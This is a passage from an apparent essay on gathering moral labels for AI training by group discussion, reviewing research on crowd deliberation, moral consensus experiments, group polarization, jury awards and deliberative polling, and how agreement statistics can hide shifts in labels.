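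Workers gave these diagnoses after the discussion, and a group that has just failed to agree has a good reason to call the case subjective. The diagnoses are therefore weak evidence that people can't argue their way to agreement on subjective cases. The sarcasm task as a whole, which the researchers had chosen for its subjectivity, was no harder to resolve than the relation task. It was slightly easier, though that difference could be chance.

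The finding on equal contributions surprised the researchers, since people usually consider balanced discussion good. In groups that reached agreement with unequal contributions, one worker may have explained a point well, leaving the others little to add, or may have talked until the others stopped replying. In groups with equal contributions, unresolved disagreement may have kept everyone writing. On the sentences with right answers, groups with equal contributions were also less likely to resolve the case correctly, which is some evidence against the idea that talkative members simply wore down people who were right.

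Workers described most of the ways of reaching agreement in the car example. Some groups resolved a case by rereading it, and others by pointing to words that someone had overlooked or to an assumption that the text didn't support. On the relation task, one worker wrote, "We were able to refer to the definition of LivedIn." Workers on the sarcasm task complained that they had no such definition. After discussion, 43% of them blamed a fuzzy definition for the disagreement, compared with 28% of workers on the relation task.

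If three workers all concluded that a review was too ambiguous to classify, the "irresolvable" option would count them as an unresolved group, even though they agreed. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a labelling project that used separate labels for agreement of this kind and for disagreement. Its annotators chose "Cannot say" when they agreed that nobody could determine whether a recording was toxic, for example because it depended on who was speaking, and "No consensus" when they could not agree on a label. Discussion of a moral item can end either way, and a model trained to express uncertainty might need to treat the two outcomes differently.

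### Did the talking improve the answers?

Schaekermann and colleagues compared the discussion groups with two small control arms on the 25 sentences with known answers. Workers in both control arms reconsidered their answers without discussion, but the 26 in one arm first saw who had agreed and disagreed with them, while the 24 in the other learned nothing about anyone else's answers. Each worker received an F1 score, which combines the share of the worker's positive labels that were right with the share of true positives the worker found. Workers who had discussed the sentences scored significantly higher than both control arms and higher than workers' original answers. Neither control arm's scores differed detectably from those of the original answers.

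Workers' scores on factual sentences improved after discussion, but not after a second look or after seeing that annotators disagreed. However, the control arms had so few people that the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from either. The scores also exclude every answer that a worker changed to "irresolvable", so a worker could raise her score by withdrawing her shakiest answers without correcting any of them. Discussion may have encouraged workers to do that.

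Schaekermann and colleagues also tested for groupthink, meaning a tendency to fall in with the majority. When groups split two to one, the majority's label won about half the time, and they concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink. The test can't support that conclusion, because the other half includes every case that stayed unresolved. The result would be the same if the dissenter gave in without arguing in half the groups and nobody changed their label in the rest. A better test would measure how often the lone dissenter persuaded the other two, counting only resolved cases.

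### MicroTalk and Cicero

Two other systems, built for questions with right answers, help show how much of the benefit comes from hearing someone else's argument. In *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), workers answered questions about difficult sentences on where people had lived. The workers never talked to one another. Each gave an answer, wrote a justification, read an opposing argument that an earlier worker had left, and could then change the answer.

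Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for those who went through all the steps. But the second group had already reached 66% before reading any opposing argument, perhaps because having to justify an answer makes people check it. That accounts for more than half of the gain, though the researchers could not rule out that different kinds of workers had stayed in the two conditions. Still, a project that gets better labels after discussion might have got much of the improvement just by asking annotators to write down their reasons.

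Opposing arguments did not always help. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as fixed a wrong one because of a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues later wrote the arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these expert arguments, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but about the same proportion of changes ended on the correct answer in both cases.

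*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stored arguments with live chat between two workers who disagreed. On the sentence task, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among 38 workers who chatted, and by 6.8 points among 12 who used a copy of the MicroTalk procedure. On a word puzzle based on the game Codenames, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. In an example from the training, the choices were "business", "card" and "knot", and the answer had to relate to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", and there is little to dispute once someone explains that business goes with corporation and a knot is a unit of speed.

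The researchers also read the transcripts and sorted the reasons why workers had changed their answers:

| Reason for changing | Sentence task | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned about the rules of the task | 18% | 17% |
| Agreed on what something in the question meant | 3% | 28% |
| Found an argument convincing | 79% | 55% |

These categories don't cover workers who gave in without being persuaded, but the accuracy figures help distinguish giving in from persuasion. When two people disagree and one of them is right, accuracy rises only if the person who is wrong yields more often than the person who is right. Better-informed workers might still have won mostly by sounding surer, but near-perfect scores on puzzles with ten possible answers are hard to explain that way.

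Some of this should carry over to moral items. Annotators on a safety project also work from written rules, and they can overlook a clause just as Cicero's workers did. Cicero gave its rules short names that workers could cite, and workers used them in 70% of discussions. A safety project could give short names to its own rules, such as its policy on slurs in quotations.

Much of this evidence depends on an answer key, which moral items don't have. Drapeau and colleagues could tell that bad arguments were misleading people only because the right answers were known. On a moral item, the same change in answers would look like successful persuasion. The way Cicero and MicroTalk selected workers would also be questionable for moral labels. Cicero admitted workers to the sentence task only if they answered every screening question correctly, and a project that did this with moral questions would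 exclude people who disagreed with its answers. MicroTalk got its best results by keeping workers whose justifications scored as complex on a readability formula, which might favour people with more schooling on moral items.

### Three people, two minutes and a moral question

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) analyzed moral judgments they collected from 3,288 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires audience judged four cases: siblings who had sex once, using contraception; parents who smothered a crying baby to save the rest of the family from soldiers; a couple who ended a pregnancy at 20 weeks; and researchers who deleted an AI program that had asked them not to. The Vancouver audience judged the AI case and a company that lets parents choose traits such as their child's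 height and intelligence.

Everyone first rated how acceptable the action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. Then they formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per case to agree on a rating. If they couldn't agree, they wrote an X. The researchers told them there was no advantage to agreeing or not agreeing. In Buenos Aires, people then gave a second private rating.

Groups agreed less often when their range was wider, meaning the distance between the highest and lowest initial ratings. What happened among groups with the same range is more revealing. If the minority tends to go along with the majority, a group at 0, 9 and 10 should agree more easily than one at 0, 5 and 10, because it has two members who already nearly agree. If agreement depends on a mediator who can talk to both sides, the group with someone at 5 should do better. Navajas and colleagues measured how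 lopsided a group was by

g = |mean − middle rating| / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, calculated here by dividing by one less than the number of people. For ratings of 0, 5 and 10, the mean and the middle rating are both 5, so g is 0. For 0, 9 and 10, the mean is 6.33, the middle rating is 9 and the standard deviation is 5.51, so g is 0.48, the highest value in the data. Symmetric groups agreed more often at both events, which favours mediation.

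The researchers acknowledge that some of the link between symmetry and agreement may not come from discussion. They had 98 students rate the Buenos Aires cases twice, with a trivia quiz in between, and afterwards sorted the students into imaginary groups of three. Among the groups that began with the widest possible range, the symmetric ones came closer together than the lopsided ones without any discussion, though the effect was small. When people at the extremes move towards the middle on a second rating, a group that already has someone in the middle needs only two members to move for the group to come together.

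The confidence ratings give better evidence of mediation. Groups agreed more often when the middle member was highly confident and, at both events, when the member with the lowest rating was unsure. People with moderate ratings were less confident on average, but 29.4% of those who chose exactly 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays". In the imaginary groups, a confident middle member had no detectable effect on how far the ratings converged, so the effect seems to depend on conversation.

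The middle member also had the most influence on the rating the group wrote down, and this influence grew with that member's confidence. Neither a simple average nor an average weighted by confidence could account for this influence. The difference from averaging matters most in lopsided groups. If a group with initial ratings of 0, 9 and 10 follows its middle member, it reports 9, whereas averaging would predict 6.3.

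The middle member's influence could also come from voting instead of mediation. Suppose the three people, at 0, 9 and 10, vote on proposals. If someone proposes 6, the people at 9 and 10 both prefer 9, and if someone proposes 10, the people at 0 and 9 both prefer 9. The middle rating beats every alternative by two votes to one, even if nobody says anything persuasive. Voting would not explain why the middle member's confidence mattered, but we can't tell from the group ratings alone whether anyone changed their mind.

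### What people thought afterwards

The second private ratings from Buenos Aires are more informative. Of the people who started at an extreme, 45.5% changed their rating after discussion, compared with 12.8% of those in the control group. The researchers recruited the control group separately, from students, so the comparison isn't randomized, but the gap is large.

Navajas and colleagues also checked whether people at opposite ends had influenced each other. In groups that reached agreement, the initial rating of the person at one extreme helped predict the later private rating of the person at the other, with a weight of about a third. The weight was close to zero in groups that failed to agree and in the imaginary groups. The link was stronger when the middle member was confident.

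So agreement usually came with some change in people's private views, which rules out the explanation that they only compromised on a number to finish the task. The cause of that change is still unclear. Groups sorted themselves into those that agreed and those that didn't, and open-minded people would be more likely both to agree and to change their views privately. Some people may also have kept the group's rating to be consistent, or followed the others' ratings rather than their reasons.

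Although private ratings changed within groups, they became more spread out across the whole Buenos Aires audience in three of the four cases. The standard deviation rose from 3.1 to 3.4 for the siblings, from 3.9 to 4.2 for the abortion and from 3.4 to 3.7 for the AI program, and fell from 3.7 to 3.5 for the smothered baby. Members of a group can move towards one another while the groups move apart, which is another reason for a labelling project to give the same item to several panels.

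Groups polarized in 41.1% of the debates, depolarized in 42.5%, and showed no change in extremity in the remaining 16.4%. Those that depolarized moved further on average (1.49 points) than those that polarized (1.11 points). Groups that reached agreement were more likely to depolarize, but less so if they had started out lopsided. The 0-9-10 case shows why. The middle member's answer of 9 is further from the midpoint than the group's mean of 6.3, so the group becomes more extreme if it agrees on her answer.

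*The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports an experiment with 50 groups of four people, 47 of which produced usable data. Participants first privately rated ten trolley dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 8. The groups then had 140 seconds per dilemma to share their views and agree on a rating, after which each person had 30 seconds to give a final private rating. The average variance of private ratings within a group fell 42%, from 5.92 to 3.42. The distance between private ratings and the group's rating fell by about half.

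The researchers attribute this to the exchange of arguments, but their design can't separate the effect of arguments from that of the other things that happened in those 140 seconds. They told participants to announce their initial views and aim for consensus. They had no comparison groups that saw only ratings, or that rated the dilemmas twice without talking. Ordinary drift is unlikely to explain a fall this large, since the analysis did not single out groups that started far apart. Conformity could explain it, though, especially as people gave their final ratings seconds after the group settled on a number, while still sitting opposite one another.

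The researchers also tracked blood oxygen in participants' brains with light sensors on the scalp. When activity in a region involved in language rose and fell together across a group, its members' private ratings moved somewhat closer to the group's rating. The link accounted for about 5% of the variation and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and a second signal from the same sensors did not show it. Even if the link holds up, it may not mean that argument changed the ratings, because people paying close attention to one another might be taking in reasons or noticing disapproval.

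### Telling persuasion from pressure

People's own reports of whether they agreed, or why they changed their minds, aren't conclusive. Koudenburg, Kutlaca and Kuppens (2023), in *The experience and emergence of attitudinal consensus in conversations*, had small groups of students discuss policies on refugees in education. In 28 groups of Dutch school students, the average feeling of consensus was 6.05 out of 7, and it was unrelated to how far the members' private attitudes differed. But in 41 groups of German university students, actual differences on the policy under discussion explained about a third of the variation between groups in felt consensus.

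Koudenburg and colleagues also counted how often people voiced agreement or disagreement, but neither count consistently predicted whether private attitudes would converge. Frequent agreement in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that anyone's view has changed.

People's explanations may also fail to show that they followed the majority. In the Reddit experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants saw other people's verdicts or certainty but no arguments. Among those who became more confident, 46% to 64% of explanations cited what others thought, depending on the display, compared with 4% in the control group. These participants had little else to cite, whereas someone who follows the majority after a discussion has also heard several respectable arguments and may sincerely give one of them as her reason.

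It takes a comparison between conditions to separate these causes, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) points out that the same is true of debates between AI models. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which AI judges gave verdicts on 280 items and then reconsidered under different conditions. The percentages for the last two rows follow from the paper's figures for the size of each step:

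| What the AI judges had when they reconsidered | Items with unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before reconsidering | 43.2% |
| A second look with no peers | 83.6% |
| Peers' verdicts | about 90% |
| Peers' verdicts and reasoning | about 94% |

The rise from the first row to the last is about 51 percentage points, but the displayed reasoning added only 4.3 of them, so comparing those two rows alone would overstate the effect of debate. Rating a second time probably explains much less of the agreement among people than it does here. In the control group of Navajas and colleagues, few people at the extremes moved when they rated again alone.

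None of the human experiments above makes the full comparison on moral items. That comparison needs one control group that rates twice alone and another that sees only the others' ratings. Schaekermann and colleagues had both groups but measured accuracy only on factual sentences. Navajas and colleagues had only the first group, and the moral alignment experiment had neither. A labelling project could fill the gap by randomly assigning annotators to rate twice alone, see their colleagues' ratings, read their colleagues' reasons without the ratings, or have an ordinary discussion. If reading reasons without ratings moved people about as far as discussion did, pressure from seeing others' ratings could not be the main cause of the change.

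An argument can persuade annotators without giving them good reasons. In MicroTalk, expert arguments were more than twice as likely to change a worker's answer, but the changes were no more likely to be right. Projects that collect moral labels can at least keep the arguments with the labels, so that others can judge whether a panel changed its mind because of a sentence it had missed, a clause in the guidelines, or a moral claim that a different panel might reject.

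## Group polarization, or why discussion can strengthen a shared leaning

Suppose five annotators rate an AI model's answer 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8, discuss it, and then privately rate it 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The critic who gave a 3 now gives a 6, perhaps because of conformity or argument. But the three who gave 6, 6 and 7 each went up a point too, although they already approved of the answer and the only objection they heard was the critic's. If discussion simply averaged people's views, those three would have stayed at 6, the group's starting average, or moved down towards it.

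The panel leaned towards "acceptable", and its average moved further that way, a shift known as group polarization. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, calls the tendency "a striking empirical regularity". Later research suggests that it depends heavily on who is in the group and how the discussion is run.

### From risky shifts to group polarization

The earliest evidence was about risk. For a master's thesis at MIT in 1961, James Stoner asked male graduate students of industrial management how much risk they would accept in a series of decisions. For example, they gave the lowest chance they would accept that a company was financially sound. They answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) reports that 12 of the 13 groups shifted towards greater risk and that the members' private opinions moved the same way.

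Other psychologists soon reproduced this "risky shift" with men and women. But they also found that groups reliably became more cautious on some decisions, such as whether to marry, or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In Stoner's data, groups shifted most on decisions where their members already leaned strongly towards risk, and little or not at all where members started near the middle of the scale.

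In 1969, Moscovici and Zavalloni showed that discussion can also polarize groups on questions that don't involve risk. They had French secondary-school students discuss President de Gaulle and Americans. The students tended to like de Gaulle and to view Americans less favourably, and discussion made them more favourable to de Gaulle and more critical of Americans. In a later experiment that Sunstein describes, white participants discussed whether white racism was responsible for the conditions that African Americans faced in cities. Discussion made those who began with more racial prejudice less inclined to say it was, and those who began with less prejudice more inclined to say so.

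Both sets of people discussed the same question, so at most one can have moved towards the right answer. Sunstein's worry about deliberation starts from this point. If discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, the discussion is no reason to trust the group's new view more than its old one.

He also separates two effects that psychologists often conflate. In a choice shift, the group's joint decision is more extreme than its members' earlier views, whereas in group polarization, the members' private judgments move. In a labelling project, a choice shift affects the group label and group polarization affects the later private ratings. The two usually occur together, but a unanimity rule could produce a choice shift alone if the members with the most extreme views are also the most stubborn.

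### Why a shared leaning grows

Psychologists have three main explanations. According to persuasive arguments theory, people's views shift because most of the reasons they hear favour one side. Suppose the members of a panel know, between them, six reasons to accept an answer and two to reject it, but each member knows only two of the reasons to accept and one of the reasons to reject. After they share everything, each knows all eight reasons, and the balance in favour has risen from one to four. Every member now has more cause to accept the answer, without having given in to anyone. If they had all known the same three reasons at the start, they would have learned nothing and their ratings should not have changed.

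The theory therefore predicts that new arguments on the other side will move a group back, and Sunstein cites evidence that they do. In one experiment, psychologists formed six-person groups with three people committed to one extreme and three to the other, and discussion moved them towards the centre. Research on such opposed subgroups found the largest movement on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies, and the smallest on public controversies such as capital punishment. That fits the theory, since most people have already heard the arguments about capital punishment. But people may also be more attached to their views on capital punishment than to their guesses about Sodom, which alone could explain the difference.

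According to social comparison theory, people want to look good to others and to themselves. Someone who thinks of herself as bold may discover that her colleagues are bolder, and move further towards risk to keep her self-image. On a moral item, one panel might admire zero tolerance of cruelty, while another might admire not being easily upset by offensive jokes. The main evidence is that people shift about half as much after only learning one another's positions as they do after discussion.

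Sunstein notes that people who see others' positions may treat them as evidence, and that concern for reputation could account for some of the additional shift when they talk. It would therefore be premature to attribute half of group polarization to vanity and half to argument. An experiment on giving up money for fairness did separate the two theories, and its results supported social influence but not persuasive arguments.

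Arvan, in *The Dark Side of Morality*, cites research suggesting that social comparison is especially likely on matters of judgment, including moral and political ones. He proposes that people polarize partly because they think individuals can discover moral truths through intuition or argument. He suggests they might polarize less if they thought of morality as something people settle by negotiating compromises. Arvan offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. A labelling project could do so by asking some panels to find the right answer and others to agree on a standard they could all accept, although the second instruction would also encourage people to hide their disagreement.

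According to self-categorization theory, the third explanation, people adjust their views to match their image of a typical member of their group, called the prototype. The prototype is the member who differs least from people inside the group and most from those outside it, so the prototype's view may not be the group's average. One way to find the prototype is to divide each member's average difference in views from a rival group by their average difference from the rest of their own group, and choose the member with the highest ratio.

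Suppose the five annotators know that a rival panel rated the same answer 2, 3 and 4. The annotator who gave a 3 scores 0.2, those who gave a 6 score 2.0, the one who gave a 7 scores 2.3 and the one who gave an 8 scores 2.0. The prototype is therefore 7, one point above the panel's average. If the rival panel had given 8, 9 and 10, the prototype would have been 6. The same five people would be drawn towards different ratings depending on which panel they wanted to differ from.

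Sunstein reports that groups polarize more when the setting emphasizes membership or introduces a rival group, and less, or not at all, when people don't feel they belong together. One-sided arguments can't easily explain this, because reminding people who belongs to the group gives them no new reasons about the question. But some of the extra polarization may be a public show of loyalty, like the rival-school effect that Lamm and colleagues reviewed, which disappeared when members answered alone.

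More than one explanation can apply to the same discussion, and each would call for a different remedy. If the panel hasn't heard some of the arguments, it needs to hear them. If annotators shift because they compare themselves with each other, the project could hide everyone's ratings until the discussion ends. If they shift because they identify with a group, the project should avoid telling them that they speak for one side.

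### Punishment ratings and dollar awards

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) describes the largest relevant experiment, in which about 3,000 mock jurors in 500 groups judged wrongdoing and considered punitive damages. These are sums that a court makes a wrongdoer pay as punishment, on top of compensation. Jurors first gave their own judgments and then deliberated. Some judgments were ratings of how severe the punishment should be, and others were dollar amounts.

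Deliberation pushed juries' ratings further in the direction they leaned at the start. Juries became harsher about conduct that already bothered their members and more lenient about conduct that did not. This is group polarization in both directions, on a question much like those that moral labelers answer.

Deliberation had a different effect on the dollar awards. It tended to raise them, which Sunstein and colleagues call a severity shift. They attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Juries frequently settled on awards, and also ratings, at least as high as any member had proposed beforehand, and sometimes higher. A weighted average of the members' first judgments cannot exceed the highest of them, so compromise alone cannot explain the awards that did.

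Deliberation also made dollar awards more erratic. If jurors had averaged their independent judgments, their awards should have been steadier than those of individuals, because high and low figures would partly cancel. Awards probably differed from ratings in this respect because dollar amounts have no upper limit. Projects that ask panels for open-ended penalties, such as how many days a platform should suspend a user for a post, may have the same problem. A panel might agree closely on how bad the post is and still choose a suspension that another panel would find absurd.

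In the jury data, the size of the shift depended on the median of the jurors' starting views and not on their spread. Sunstein compares two imaginary groups on a scale from −5 to +5. One starts at 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and the other at 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4. Both have a median of 2, but views in the second are much further apart. A labelling panel with some visible disagreement may therefore still polarize if it leans one way overall.

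### Like-minded groups in Colorado

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 citizens of Colorado and put them in like-minded groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups were from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others were from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

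The shift also appeared in the ratings participants later gave in private. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after deliberation.

The sample was small, and the study compared like-minded groups only with their own earlier answers, so it cannot show that mixed groups would have moved less. Still, the pattern would matter to a company with labelling offices in two such cities. Each office could report rising agreement among its own staff while the labels from the two offices grew less alike. A model trained on both sets would be trained on two contradictory standards, and neither office's agreement figures would reveal the conflict.

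### Moral dilemmas in small groups

*Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* (Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay-Tsoory, 2025) compares like-minded groups with mixed ones on explicitly moral questions. In the experiment, 188 people in 47 groups of four judged ten trolley dilemmas. The researchers say they had already used the raw data in a study of conformity. The design matches that of *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, which also collected private ratings from 1 to 8 before and after a timed discussion and also had 47 usable groups. The two papers therefore probably analyse the same conversations and should not count as independent evidence.

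Sobeh and colleagues called a group like-minded on a dilemma if all four members began on the same side of the scale. They measured how far each person's rating moved toward or away from the nearest end. On average, ratings moved 0.186 points closer to an end after like-minded discussions and 0.19 points further away after mixed ones. In their statistical model, the estimated difference was 0.395 points, with an effect size (f²) of 0.169, which they describe as medium.

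Those movements are small. Converted to a scale from 0 to 10, the rise in like-minded groups would be about 0.27 points, less than a quarter of the 1.2-point rise in the five-annotator example. It would still change labels close to a cutoff. If panels' average ratings were spread evenly between 5 and 8, and discussion raised all of them by 0.27, about 9% would cross the threshold of 6.5.

Recordings of 422 discussions suggest one reason for the difference. Coders noted whether anyone had argued for each side:

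| Members' first private ratings | Discussions | Both sides voiced |
|---|---|---|
| All four on one side | 98 | 28% |
| Three against one | 150 | 60% |
| Two against two | 174 | 75% |

In most of the like-minded discussions, participants heard arguments for only one side, as persuasive arguments theory predicts. This also happened in about 40% of the three-against-one discussions, even though one participant disagreed with the rest, perhaps because the dissenter preferred to keep quiet. The same could happen in the panel of five, where only one annotator starts below the midpoint.

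The study measures how extreme individuals are, not how extreme the group's average is. In mixed groups, the two can move in opposite directions. In the example from Lamm and colleagues, a lone dissenter moved towards the midpoint, which pushed the average away from it. In like-minded groups, the two measures give the same result as long as nobody crosses the midpoint, so the evidence that like-minded groups polarize is stronger than the evidence that mixed groups' averages moderate.

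Group membership was random, so extreme people had not sought each other out. But groups all on one side usually also start with a more lopsided average than mixed groups. It is therefore unclear whether the absence of opponents or the stronger initial leaning had the larger effect, though the jury data suggest it was the leaning.

The researchers also measured brain activity with light sensors. The gap between like-minded and mixed groups was smaller when members' activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex rose and fell together. They suggest that this synchrony reflects a flexible, shared frame of mind, but caution against treating it as a cause. The model for this region passed a correction for testing ten regions, but the interaction itself (p = 0.033) would not. For now, the finding about group composition is more useful for a labelling project.

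### When discussion moderates views

The main evidence that discussion need not polarize people comes from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers draw a random sample of the public, randomly assign participants to small groups, and give them balanced briefing materials in advance. Participants alternate between moderated discussions and sessions in which they question a panel of experts. They report their views in anonymous questionnaires before and after.

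In Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, Fishkin and his co-authors reply to the claim that deliberation drives groups to extremes. They pooled 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. They put all attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated polarization as

P = (m₂ − m₁) × S

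where m₁ and m₂ are the group's average before and after, and S is +1 if the group began above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it began below. P is positive if the average moved towards the nearer end of the scale.

Groups moved away from the midpoint in only 45.4% of cases. On average they moved slightly towards it, by 0.022, which equals 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Views within groups became a little more alike, with the standard deviation falling in 59.5% of cases, but by only 0.013 on average. In the three-person groups in Buenos Aires, polarization was similarly about as common as depolarization.

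People did change their minds. Ignoring direction, individual attitudes moved by 0.203 on average and group averages by 0.092. If people in groups of about 15 had changed their answers independently and at random, group averages would have moved by about 0.05. Members of the same group therefore seem to have shifted together on many issues, but slightly more often towards the midpoint than away from it.

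Luskin and colleagues argue that this roughly even split between polarization and moderation is a sign of good discussion. If people changed their views mainly to gain approval or avoid conflict, groups should usually polarize. If people weighed the merits, they would move towards the views they would hold after considering everything relevant. Those views might lie on either side of where they began, so groups should polarize about as often as they moderate.

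But random changes in people's answers would also produce an even split, moving groups towards the nearer end about half the time, and social pressure could do the same by pushing some groups outward and others inward. The split is consistent with careful deliberation but doesn't prove it, because, as the researchers accept, nobody can observe the views people would hold after unlimited reflection. The data do rule out the idea that every organized discussion of a contested question will make groups noticeably more extreme.

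Sunstein had already accepted that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarize. He credited their distinctive setting, particularly the materials that set out competing claims. Luskin and colleagues, like Sunstein, expect everyday conversation among like-minded people to polarize them. They still disagree, mostly about how typical each kind of discussion is and which features of a deliberative poll prevent polarization.

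Luskin and colleagues emphasize three features. First, participants do not have to reach a consensus or make any collective decision. Second, moderators discourage them from announcing their overall position, for example by a show of hands, though participants can discuss what a policy would do and whether that would be good. Third, random sampling and assignment keep the groups mixed. They acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on what each feature contributes.

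Groups in the trolley experiment had no briefing or moderator and had to aim for consensus. Yet averaged across all discussions, like-minded and mixed, individual ratings moved about 0.1 points toward the middle of the scale. Polarization appeared only when the like-minded groups were analyzed separately. The average from deliberative polls, where most groups are mixed, could hide the same effect. So the two sets of results are compatible, and mixed membership may explain much of the moderation in both.

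Balanced materials can change people's views a great deal when those views rest on checkable facts. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that, in deliberations Fishkin describes, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of these Republicans had worried that such immigrants paid no taxes and might bring crime, but the discussions supplied evidence that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Persuasive arguments theory would predict depolarization here because this information was new and went against the group's initial leaning.

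Some moral labels rest on factual mistakes that a briefing can correct. For example, an annotator may call a model's advice harmful because she wrongly believes a medicine is dangerous. When annotators agree on the facts but differ about values, a briefing has less to correct, and its author has to decide which moral arguments to include. Those choices can then influence every panel in the same way, and randomly assigning annotators to panels won't cancel that influence. A project could ask people who disagree about the issue to approve the briefing before annotators see it.

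Mixing panels may also disadvantage members with low social status. Sunstein argues that they tend to have the least influence in mixed groups, so their views may develop only if they can first talk among themselves. Speakers of a stigmatized dialect, for instance, might need a separate discussion to work out why a seemingly harmless phrase is insulting. In deliberative polls, however, group averages moved towards the initial views of men, or of better-educated or richer members, in slightly fewer than half of cases, which is some evidence against dominance by these members. But moderators and organizers had designed those events to keep discussion fair, and an ordinary labelling meeting may have neither.

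### How agreement can hide a shift

The ratings that opened this section show what a project could miss:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Private ratings | 3, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Variance | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| Pairs of annotators within one point | 40% | 80% |
| Label, with a threshold of 6.5 | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

Agreement statistics measure how close ratings are to one another, not where they fall on the scale. The discussion improved agreement by any usual measure. The variance fell by 80%, and twice as many pairs of annotators came within a point of each other. A panel that ended at 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 would have the same figures, including a variance of 0.56, but its mean would be 6.2, so the answer would not get the label.

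The flip would have happened even if the dissenter had stayed at 3. With the other three each moving up a point, the mean would still have reached 6.6, but the variance would have risen to 3.44, and the project team might have noticed that something was wrong. Her move made the panel look healthier and raised the mean further.

One panel's shift would matter little if other panels shifted in the opposite direction. In a large data set, that depends on the recruitment pool. Suppose a project draws panels of five at random and asks whether a certain kind of answer is acceptable. Even before anyone talks, the pool's leaning determines how many panels share it:

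| Pool members who say "acceptable" | Panels with an "acceptable" majority | Panels with no dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

If the pool is evenly divided, few panels are like-minded, and those few lean each way equally often. If 70% of the pool leans towards "acceptable", like-minded panels are nearly three times as common, and about 99% of them lean that way too. The trolley experiment suggests that like-minded panels will polarize, so in that pool their shifts would add up instead of cancelling.

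A simple model shows how discussion can build on a recruitment bias. Let p be the average private rating in the pool, q the average in the public that the labels should represent, and c the midpoint. Suppose discussion increases each panel's distance from the midpoint by a fraction k. The average discussed rating is then c + (1 + k)(p − c), and it misses the public's average by

error = (p − q) + k(p − c)

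The first term is the recruitment bias, which would exist without discussion, and the second is what discussion adds. If the pool averages 6.2, the public 5.2 and k is 0.2, the error grows from 1.0 to 1.24. Recruiting more panels from the same pool would make the labels more precise but no closer to the public's view. Discussion can also reduce the error. If the pool averages 4.5 and the public 4.0, polarization lowers the discussed ratings to 4.4 and the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, but only because the pool shares the public's leaning in a weaker form.

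A team that meets regularly may drift further than a panel that meets once. Sunstein suggests that repeated discussion could move a group beyond any position its members first held, especially if people who dislike the direction leave. This was conjecture, as he knew of no experiments on repeated discussions. But if annotators quit because they disagree with the team's standards, the team loses dissent that might have slowed the drift.

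Selecting labels by agreement can compound the problem. Many developers would reasonably trust high-agreement items more than disputed ones, and some might train only on the high-agreement items. If like-minded panels have become both more extreme and closer in their ratings, that filter would keep their labels and discard those from panels whose members still disagreed. A developer who has kept the private ratings from before discussion can check for polarization by grouping panels by the side they started on and testing whether their averages moved further toward that side than those of annotators who rated twice without talking.

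## Whether discussion shifts moral verdicts towards consequences

Group polarization moves a panel further towards the side it already favoured. Several psychologists have asked whether discussion also pushes groups towards one kind of moral answer, whichever side they start on. If groups are readier than individuals to approve of breaking a rule for a good result, labels collected after discussion will be more permissive about such acts than the annotators' individual judgments, and putting people with different initial views on each panel won't correct this.

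### What counts as a utilitarian answer

Most of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would prevent a larger harm to others, as in the trolley dilemmas in earlier sections. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Psychologists call approval of pulling or pushing "utilitarian", because utilitarianism judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being. They call refusal "deontological", because deontological theories put duties and prohibitions first.

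Calling a verdict "utilitarian" describes the answer and not the reasoning behind it. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, give the example of people with strong psychopathic traits, who tend to give more utilitarian answers. This is probably because they mind less about harming the one person, not because they care more about the five who would be saved. When researchers report that groups are more utilitarian, they mean only that groups approve of more sacrifices.

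### Groups that approved more than their members did

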